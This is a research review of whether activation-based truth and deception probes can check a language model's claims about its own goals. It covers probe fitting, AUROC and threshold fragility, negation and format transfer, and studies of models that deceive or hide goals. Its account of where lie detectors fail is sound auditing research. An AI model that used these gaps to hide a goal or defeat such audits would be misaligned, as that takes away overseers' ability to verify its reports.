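# Whether truth and deception probes generalize to a language model's statements about its own goals

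## What truth and deception probes measure

Truth and deception probes are small classifiers that take a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and estimate whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. Researchers have mostly trained them on facts about the world and on lies that a prompt told the model to tell. But an auditor who asks a model whether it has an aim that it hides from its users may want to use a probe to check the answer.

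The text of a model's answer gives little evidence of whether it has a hidden aim, because models with and without one can give the same denial. Admissions need checking too, since a model could confess to an aim it does not have. Access also affects what auditors can find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing exercise in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Yet companies resist giving such access in order to protect trade secrets and privacy.

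### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector it receives. An activation is the vector at one token after one layer, and a probe usually takes just one of a prompt's many activations as input. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used the activation at the last token of each statement after layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, a small open model whose activations have 4,096 entries. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) saved 35 vectors from Gemma 3 4B at the last token of each prompt, one for the input and one for each of the 34 layers. Each vector has 2,560 numbers, which makes close to 90,000 numbers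 per prompt.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose which tokens to probe by swapping activations. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking for a verdict on the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, for which the claim is true. Swaps in three places pushed the model's verdict towards TRUE: the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the last words before the verdict. They thought the model probably stored the statement's truth value at the end of the statement, because it has processed the whole statement by then, so they trained their probes there.

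Most researchers choose which layer to probe by trying several. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) trained a classifier at every layer to check what models say about sentience, then kept the one that did best on questions held back from training. The best classifier usually came from a middle layer.

### Fitting a direction

A truth probe is trained on statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false sentence for each of several hundred large cities, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so that a probe could not score well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. They ran the model on every sentence,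 saved the activation *a* with its label *y* (1 for true, 0 for false), fitted the probe on 80% of the sentences and kept the rest for testing.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. In logistic regression, the commonest way to find the weights, the probability that a statement is true is

p(a) = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize

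−Σ [ y log p(a) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(a)) ],

often with a penalty on large weights. Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler probe that needs no optimization. Their mass-mean probe takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the vector from one to the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(a) = σ(θ·a),

after subtracting the overall mean from every activation.

An example with two entries per activation shows how a mass-mean probe scores statements. Suppose two true statements have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (2, 3). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), and their difference is θ = (3, 0). The overall mean is (2.5, 2), so the mass-mean score is 3 × (first entry − 2.5). The true statements score 1.5 and 7.5, which the logistic function σ turns into probabilities of 0.82 and more than 0.99. The false ones score −7.5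 and −1.5, which give probabilities of less than 0.01 and 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all four correctly.

Logistic regression finds a different direction. Within each class, the two statements differ by (2, 2), which could reflect any property unrelated to truth, such as how well known the city is. Without a penalty, logistic regression tends towards the line that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and that line runs parallel to this unrelated difference. The weights are therefore proportional to (1, −1). With w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, both true statements score 1.5 and both false ones score −1.5. The second entry gets a negative weight, even though its average is the same in both classes, because that cancels the effect of the unrelated property on the score.

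Both probes classify these four statements correctly, but they can disagree on other kinds of text. If a new kind of text raises the second entry by 2 and leaves the first unchanged, a true statement at (4, 2) moves to (4, 4). The mass-mean probe still gives it 0.99, while logistic regression gives it 0.38 and wrongly calls it false. For a false statement about an exceptionally famous city, at (4, 5), logistic regression is correct, with a score of −1.5, and the mass-mean probe is wrong, giving it 0.99. An auditor cannot tell from training accuracy which change to expect.

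Mass-mean probes and logistic regression have each done better in different experiments. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how far the model then treated false statements as true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means full conversion. With probes fitted to the city sentences and tested on Spanish translations in LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction reached 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, so the mass-mean direction seems closer to what the model uses. Kaiser and Enderby, however, got substantially higher accuracy on held-back questions with logistic regression. Other researchers use different classifiers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) covers support vector machines, which look directly for the widest gap between true and false statements, and small neural networks, which are not linear.

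Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using labels. They completed each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", then searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Averaged over five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When wrong answers placed in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy did not fall. This raised hopes of separating what a model knows from what it says. A few months later, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on 6,084 labelled sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and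 scientific facts. They always tested it on a topic left out of training, and its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark followed in October 2023 with cleaner sentences, linear probes and the swapping experiments.

### What the labels mean

A truth probe's labels record whether statements are factually true, regardless of what any model believes. For example, "Baghdad is in China" is labeled false. Marks and Tegmark explicitly define truth as the factuality of plain statements. They exclude dishonest expressions of opinion, such as "I like that plan", and false answers that a model gives because the prompt asked for them. On statements this easy, the labels also match what most people believe and very likely match what the model believes, so a good score can't show whether the probe detects factual truth, common belief or the model's own belief.

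In this work, a belief is an internal representation of how things are that guides what the model does. The term does not imply consciousness. Kaiser and Enderby adopt four conditions from Herrmann and Levinstein for calling a representation a belief: it should be accurate where the model would be expected to be right, it should stay logically consistent when the wording changes, it should work across subjects, and the model's outputs should depend on it.

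A lie is a statement that the model makes while believing it false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use this definition in *Did you lie?* and note that it is wider than the everyday one, which usually also requires an intent to deceive. They also require the model to hold the contrary belief when it makes the statement, whereas some earlier work counted a statement as a lie if the model showed the contrary belief in any context. Their example is a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex, with no belief either way.

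A model's report is sincere if it matches what the model believes, even if that belief is wrong. A model that has a hidden aim but no accurate belief about it can therefore deny the aim sincerely, even though the denial is false. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge, which is recognizing what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is stating it faithfully. The sincere false denial is a failure of self-knowledge. Deception probes are meant to detect only lies, which are failures of self-expression.

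The labels used to train deception probes come from how a model behaves under instructions. In the data that Goyal and colleagues used, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation) either asks for a truthful answer or tells the model to deceive. An answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Its correct answers in other conditions are the evidence of what it believes. The labels depend even more on the instruction in a widely used probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Cooney and colleagues rebuilt. That probe is trained on factual sentences placed after an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The final five words of each sentence are cut off, and the probe learns from the last five tokens that remain. The cut removes much of what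 would make the sentence true or false, so the label depends almost entirely on the prompt. A probe trained this way may respond to the model's intention to mislead, or only to the instruction to do so.

### Scores and thresholds

A probe outputs a numerical score. One way researchers evaluate these scores is with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so AUROC measures how well the probe ranks answers without depending on a particular threshold. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

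An auditor who has to decide whether a particular answer is a lie needs a threshold. Balanced accuracy measures how well a probe classifies answers at a fixed threshold. It is the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is again 0.5, however rare lies are in the test set. But when lies are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If 10 answers in 10,000 are lies, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers raises about 100 false alarms and catches at most 10 lies. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate first. They run the probe on ordinary answers, which they assume are honest, and set the threshold so that only 1% score above it. Cooney and colleagues did this with responses to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.

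The auditor then uses the same threshold on new material, where it can fail even if the probe still ranks lies above ordinary answers as well as it did before. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at 2.2, a score that one in a hundred ordinary answers exceeds. In the table, higher scores mean "more likely a lie", and the second row repeats the first with every score lowered by 2, as might happen when the subject or format of the conversation changes.

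| Setting | Honest answers | Lies | AUROC | Lies caught | Honest answers passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.88 |
| Shifted | −3, −2, −1, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 |

In both rows, the probe correctly ranks 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer. But at the old threshold, it misses every lie in the second row. A new threshold of 0.2 would bring balanced accuracy back to 0.88, but the auditor needs labeled examples from the new setting to find it.

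When Cooney and colleagues moved the Goldowsky-Dill probe from lies told under instruction to models trained to hide a behaviour, its median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 and its median balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52. The probe's scores still carried some information about which responses were deceptive, but its classifications were barely better than chance. Thresholds are fragile even when the material stays the same. When the same researchers corrected the calibration code released with the probe, the share of lies it caught at a 1% false positive rate dropped from at least 96% to 73.2%.

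Sometimes a probe also gets worse at ranking lies above honest statements when the kind of lie changes, and no choice of threshold can fix that. The probes of Goyal and colleagues, given full access and all the training data, averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned traces of the system prompt that asked for the lie.

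How accurate a probe must be depends on the claim an auditor wants it to support. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a lie detector can provide a moderate but useful signal as one tool among several, from a strong hope, that it can support statements such as "this model does not believe that it has goal G" with a probability of at least 95%. An AUROC of 0.75 may be enough for the weak hope. The strong hope requires a threshold with a known error rate for answers about hidden goals, but there are no labelled examples from the most important case, a highly capable model that developed such a goal on its own.

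## Why a statement about oneself is a different test from a statement of fact

Whether "Paris is in France" is true depends on geography, not on which language model says it. "I have no hidden goals" can be true of one model and false of another, and a model that says it falsely may be lying or may not know its own goals. Training a probe on sentences about cities and chemical elements does not prepare it for these differences.

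### What a probe could be reading

For ordinary facts, the same labels fit what is true, what most text says, and what the model believes, so they cannot show which of these a probe detects. The labels usually also match what the model is about to say. A statement about the model's own goals can have some of these four properties without the others. The table shows how a probe that detected only one property would classify some invented examples. It assumes that in most of the text a model learns from, AI assistants deny having hidden goals.

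| Statement and model | What is true | What most text says | What the model believes | What the model is about to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", from any capable model | true | true | true | true |
| "I have no hidden goals", from a model that has none and knows it | true | true | true | true |
| The same denial, from a model that has a hidden goal and knows it | false | true | false | true |
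| The same denial, from a model that has a hidden goal but believes it has none | false | true | true | true |
| "I have no hidden goals", put to a model that has none and knows it, but is about to confess to one | true | true | true | false |

A probe that tracks what the model is about to say labels a lie true, as it would any other answer the model gave. A probe that tracks common text labels a given statement the same way for every model. If the training text had consisted mostly of stories about scheming machines, that label would be "false" even for honest models. Only a probe that tracks belief distinguishes a lying model from an honestly mistaken one. To detect the mistaken model's error as well, a probe would have to find traces of the goal that the model does not use when it describes itself.

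A model's judgement can differ from the facts on ordinary questions too. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, constructed cases in which a model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. When the model was confident, probes fitted to correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, so they followed the model's judgement more than the facts. This could help an auditor looking for lies, since a lie departs from what the model believes. But a sincere model also says what it judges to be right, so these cases don't show whether the probe would still follow the model's belief when the model lies.

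*Not One Belief* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. Its experiment fitted a truthfulness probe after a model's first answer, then applied the frozen probe again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept, which could reflect a belief or just the answer the model was about to give. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises another possibility, that truth probes track how coherent or likely a statement is, and an assistant is very likely to say "I have no hidden goals."

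### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe's rejection of a model's denial does not by itself show that the model lied. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined what such disagreements consist of. It tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three collections: yes-no questions taken from searches, science exam questions, and true or false factual claims. It compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer with those from a linear probe. The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by less than 1 percentage point for GPT-J on the search questions and by more than 20 points on the factual claims.

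Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe has low confidence. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe each do better on different questions. Liu and colleagues reserve "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, without claiming that the model intends anything. Confident contradictions were rare on the search and science questions, but there were a significant number on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Combining the model's probabilities with the probe's beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. That would be odd if the model's answers were just corrupted versions of what the probe read.

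Both models are small and old, and Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment, so the proportions may be quite different today. Still, explanations other than lying remain possible. Liu and colleagues could separate the probe's errors from "deception" because they knew the right answers, but an auditor asking about hidden goals does not know them.

### Four conditions for exposing an insincere report

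A probe can expose an insincere report about a goal only if four conditions hold. There must be a stable fact about the model's goals, the model must represent that fact, the probe must read the activations that contain this representation, and the threshold that the auditor set on other material must also work for statements about goals.

A model may pursue a goal in some conversations but not in others, depending on the prompt or the character it speaks as. If so, "I have no hidden goals" has no fixed truth value, and a probe's score for that statement applies at most to the conversation that produced it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) handles a related problem for factual questions by defining a model's default belief as what its usual assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions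 on which the assistant disagreed with the known truth. This definition is of little use for hidden goals, because an assistant with a hidden goal may have an incentive to deny it every time.

Training could also make a model favour some outcome without representing that it does. If it denied this tendency, the denial would be false but sincere, and even a perfect belief probe would not flag it. *Truthful AI* (2021) anticipated this problem, noting that a lie detector compares a system's statements with its beliefs, so a system with false beliefs could say many false things without setting it off. Experiments are needed to find out how often models know their own dispositions.

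A model may represent its goal accurately in a layer, at a token or along a direction that the probe does not read. The probe's output then depends on whatever else varies in the activations, so it can misclassify both lies and honest answers. A different probe might still work. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but that training on all the study's kinds of truth together gave a general direction.

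If only the threshold fails to carry over, the probe still ranks reports correctly but misclassifies them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, for example, applied a probe trained on plain text to factual statements in chat format. The direction still worked, but the scores had shifted by a constant, so the paper reports differences between scores rather than absolute values. An auditor with a single denial from one model can't do the same, because there is no second score to compare it with.

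Researchers need reliably labeled test cases to tell these failures apart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far seem valuable but insufficient alone. A model's statement about its own goals is especially hard to label because the label depends on both what those goals are and what the model believes they are.

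### Why accuracy on facts is weak evidence of belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that an accurate truth probe does not necessarily detect a model's beliefs. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that classified 81% to 83% of the original scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, classified only 37% to 41% of the negated ones correctly, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the original facts plus 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

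Researchers can add negated sentences to the training data, as Marks and Tegmark soon did. Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general objection, which better data only partly answers. To train a probe with labels, researchers need sentences whose truth the model could know and that people can label without dispute. True sentences of this kind also tend to be widely believed, printed in textbooks, verifiable online, or socially acceptable to assert. Careful selection can remove some of these overlaps, but removing all of them would require sentences that nobody can label with confidence. A model's denial of hidden goals differs from the training sentences because nobody can look up whether it is true. It is still acceptable for an assistant to assert, so a probe that had learned to detect acceptability would classify it as true whether or not it was.

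They also question whether even an accurate probe reveals what the model believes. Suppose you forecast share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. You could forecast well by reversing his advice, but your forecasts would not be his beliefs, which would still guide what he buys. Similarly, a probe is trained to match the labels using any information in the activations, regardless of how the model uses that information.

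Dropping the labels, as Burns and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. Their requirement that the two probabilities add up to 1 does not single out truth, because for a statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" fits the requirement as well as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, its accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, one probe gave positive sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true. It had mostly learned to detect negation. Trained on pairs such as "I have a hidden goal" and "I have no hidden goal", a probe could meet the same requirement by detecting the word "no".

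### What would count as a belief about oneself

The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, later turned these objections into criteria. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets the criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which Kaiser and Enderby adopted. They leave open whether any language model has a representation that qualifies.

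Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy on questions the model should get right, because true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where you start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. For self-reports, the easy questions would be ones like "I am a language model" or "I am answering in English". The correct answers to these also match common text about assistants, so success on them would provide little evidence about hidden goals.

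A probe's verdicts should be coherent across negations, combinations and rewordings of sentences, and auditors can check this without knowing which sentences are true. We do not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not believe both that it is and that it isn't. Likewise, a probe that accepts "I have no hidden goals" should reject "There is an aim I keep from my users". Failing this test would be strong evidence against the probe, but passing would be weaker evidence for it, because a probe that tracked a consistent picture of how assistants describe themselves would also pass.

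Uniformity across subjects matters here because hidden goals are a new subject for a probe trained on facts. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject and so have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no systematic way to read them. Herrmann and Levinstein also expect that better methods could find a more complicated pattern that holds across subjects where a single direction does not. A model may therefore have beliefs about itself even if a fact probe fails on its self-reports.

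Researchers can test for use, meaning whether the model's outputs depend on a representation, by altering the representation and seeing whether behaviour changes. For lies, it is hard to know what change to expect because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for telling the truth. If altering an activation makes a model that said "I have no hidden goals" admit to one, the activation might represent a belief about the goal or only a plan to deny it. The evidence would be more convincing if the model's behaviour also changed elsewhere, for example if it stopped concealing the goal while working on tasks.

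They leave aside how beliefs should persist over time. This matters a good deal for self-reports, because a model's representation of its goals might change as an auditor keeps asking about them during a conversation.

### Probes fitted only on honest answers

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the training data could not show whether a probe detected the truth or the answer the task called for. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the flag. To play well, the model must tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. The prompt changes the letters and their meanings on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by learning that one letter means 1.

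On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on them to read the truth therefore has exactly the same labels as one trained to read the prescribed answer, and the two come out as a single probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the labels are opposites, which fixes a relation between the probe's two scores:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

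Here AUROC compares trials where the value is 1 with trials where it is 0. A probe that perfectly predicts the prescribed answer on rival trials has an AUROC of 0 for the truth, even if the activations clearly encode the truth.

Jayabahu trained some models with a reward of +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for deceiving a rival, and instructed others to deceive rivals. He fitted one set of probes on ally trials only and another on both ally and rival trials, then tested both sets on held-out rival trials at the final layer. The table shows some of the results.

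| Model | Rivals given a false answer | AUROC for truth, fitted on allies only | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, but gives all rivals the same value | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
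| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, but gives all rivals the same value | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An auditor who saw only the score of 0.006 might conclude that Gemma had hidden or erased the truth, but a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials recovered it perfectly. In the two models that gave every rival the same value, ally-only probes stayed fairly close to the truth instead of reversing. So fitting on honest answers can produce a probe that reverses or one that roughly tracks the truth, and testing on more honest answers may not reveal which. In an instructed Llama-3.1-8B with a different system prompt, two probes classified every held-back ally trial correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

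Jayabahu describes substantial limits to these results. The mixed-fit probes, which were fitted on both kinds of trial, had about twice as many examples as the others, and he ran no comparison with equal numbers. The prompt states the flag, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a mixed-fit probe on an instructed Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. However, no model deceived reliably on that version of the task. The model also may not use a value that a probe can read. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed-fit direction made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful.

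When a model's goals are hidden, auditors usually can't fit a probe on both honest answers and lies about those goals. They can collect any number of answers that they presume to be honest, which correspond to the ally trials. But they would also need labelled lies about the goals, and an auditor who had those would already know that the model lies about them. The goal is also not normally written in the prompt, so the perfect scores for a stated flag are weak evidence that a probe could find it.

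### Sentences about the probe's own verdict

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can capture truth exactly, whatever its training data. His argument adapts Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own complete truth predicate. Any truth probe will misclassify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe's output is FALSE, which is an error. If the sentence is false, the output is not FALSE, so it must be TRUE, which is also an error.

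A real probe simply misclassifies the sentence, because whichever verdict it outputs, the sentence has the opposite truth value. The argument also applies to non-linear probes, since it only requires a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, as English can.

Jansma tested a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly, but its scores on sentences about its own verdict were scattered. He offers this only as an illustration. He also considers allowing truth values between 0 and 1. If negation turns a value v into 1 − v, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the value 1/2. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the contradiction back, because it is fully true if its score is below 0.5 and fully false otherwise. Ruling out such sentences would require restricting what the language can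 express.

The argument depends on a sentence whose truth is tied to the probe's output. Self-reference alone doesn't cause the problem, and Jansma's probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately. "I have no hidden goals" refers to the speaker, but its truth depends on the model's goals, not on the probe's output. Even "Your probe will score this sentence as true" causes no contradiction, because either score would be correct. A contradiction arises only if a model that knows about the probe says something like "Your probe will score this sentence as false", and an auditor can avoid that by asking about something else. A probe could therefore be right about every ordinary report of a goal and still be wrong about Jansma's sentence.

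## Truth probes across topics, wordings and formats

If a model represented the truth of every statement in the same way, a probe trained on statements about cities would also work on statements about goals. Early transfer experiments made this seem possible. Marks and Tegmark trained a mass-mean probe on sentences comparing two numbers, and it classified statements about Spanish translations of words with 97% accuracy in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of this transfer wording alone could explain. It trained a classifier on the same number comparisons, using only their words and no activations. The classifier got 49% of the translations right, so the probes had detected more than shared vocabulary.

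The wording-only classifier also helps to interpret poor transfer. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", it got every statement wrong, because changing that one word reverses the truth of a comparison between the same two numbers. The probe for the 13B model did little better, with 7% accuracy. The probe for the 70B model had 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing but far above what a probe would score if it depended only on wording.

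### Negation and the two truth directions

"I have no hidden goals" is a negated sentence, and Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on affirmative facts did worse than guessing on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues explained this failure with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. The difference between the average true and false activations is therefore proportional to

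t_G + t_P for affirmative sentences, and t_G − t_P for negated ones.

A mass-mean probe fitted to affirmative sentences uses the first of these vectors. On negated sentences, it separates true from false by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions in models of different families and sizes, and called the pattern universal. The first, t_G, separates true from false sentences in the same way whether they are affirmative or negated. The second, t_P, reverses sign between affirmative and negated sentences. A probe that learns the sum of the two from affirmative sentences alone will rank false negated sentences above true ones if t_P is longer than t_G. Training on both kinds of sentence lets t_P cancel out.

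Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on other affirmative sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant and the probe worked on negated sentences too. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction pattern reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. An auditor who chose a layer by probe accuracy on affirmative sentences could easily pick one where the probe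 reverses on negated sentences.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Bao and colleagues, reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in the two Llama-2-7B models. They succeeded on four in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the earlier negation failures came more from the models than from the probes. Their choice of layer may also have contributed. They used one layer per model, and for the 8B models it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions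 equally strong.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements rather than reusing probes trained on affirmative ones, and the new probes worked about as well as those for the original statements. They therefore attribute the negation problem to the trained probe, while Bao and colleagues attribute it to the model. Both results are consistent with a model that encodes the truth of affirmative and negated statements along different directions.

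### Rewording, instructions and harder questions

Haller and colleagues also made statements less familiar in form without changing their meaning. They added typos and punctuation, rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. Then they retrained probes on each altered version to see whether true and false statements remained separable. They tested ten models and four datasets.

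On simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 for the original sentences and fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it further without making the text measurably less predictable. On exam questions, the AUROC fell about as steeply for those the model answered correctly as for the full set. Larger models were not more robust, as Llama 3.1 70B showed the steepest decline of the models compared and Gemma-3 4B hardly declined at all. These results are for retrained probes, so an auditor who applies a probe to reworded text without retraining it may get worse results.

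*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction on paraphrases without retraining it. The models had been fine-tuned on wrong answers, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, including those that only replaced individual words. The fine-tuning may have made these models unusually sensitive to wording, so the drop could be smaller in ordinary models.

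Asking a model to assess a statement also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, probes trained on the two formats had almost perpendicular directions. In some layers, a probe trained on bare statements did much worse on the question format. But probes trained with differently worded instructions had similar directions, and instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. An auditor who plans to question a model should therefore probably train the probe on answers to questions rather than on bare statements.

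Transfer also gets worse when a model has to combine more information to judge a statement. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." On similar claims about five cities, its AUROC was only 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve the harder problems, and the length of the statements may itself have caused difficulties. Some of a model's claims about itself may resemble these counting problems. The model might retrieve "I am a language model" as a fact, but have to combine many cases to judge "I rarely flatter users".

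### From statements to conversations

Probes trained on plain statements can also assess answers to questions. Bao and colleagues applied one to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers were correct more often than the full set, but an auditor could not treat the acceptance of any one answer as strong evidence that it was correct.

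Those answers came at the end of the text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested what happens when the conversation continues. They turned 5,202 statements into conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. Three short formats ended with that statement, and longer versions added unrelated small talk after it. In two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, they always read the activation at the last token. Probes trained on plain statements or on one short format transferred well to other short formats but poorly to the longer conversations.

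Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the small talk weakened the model's attention to the earlier statement. They ended each conversation with a fixed request that the model consider whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations but slightly reduced transfer between the short formats. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. An auditor could instead read the activation at the end of the model's denial, before the conversation moves on, but Ichmoukhamedov and Martens did not test this.

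Two design choices make these results harder to apply to an audit. The researchers took the false statements from existing datasets, so they did not test deception by the models themselves. They also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before training and testing. This removes any constant shift between formats, but an auditor with a single self-report cannot compute that average.

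### A spectrum of general and specific directions

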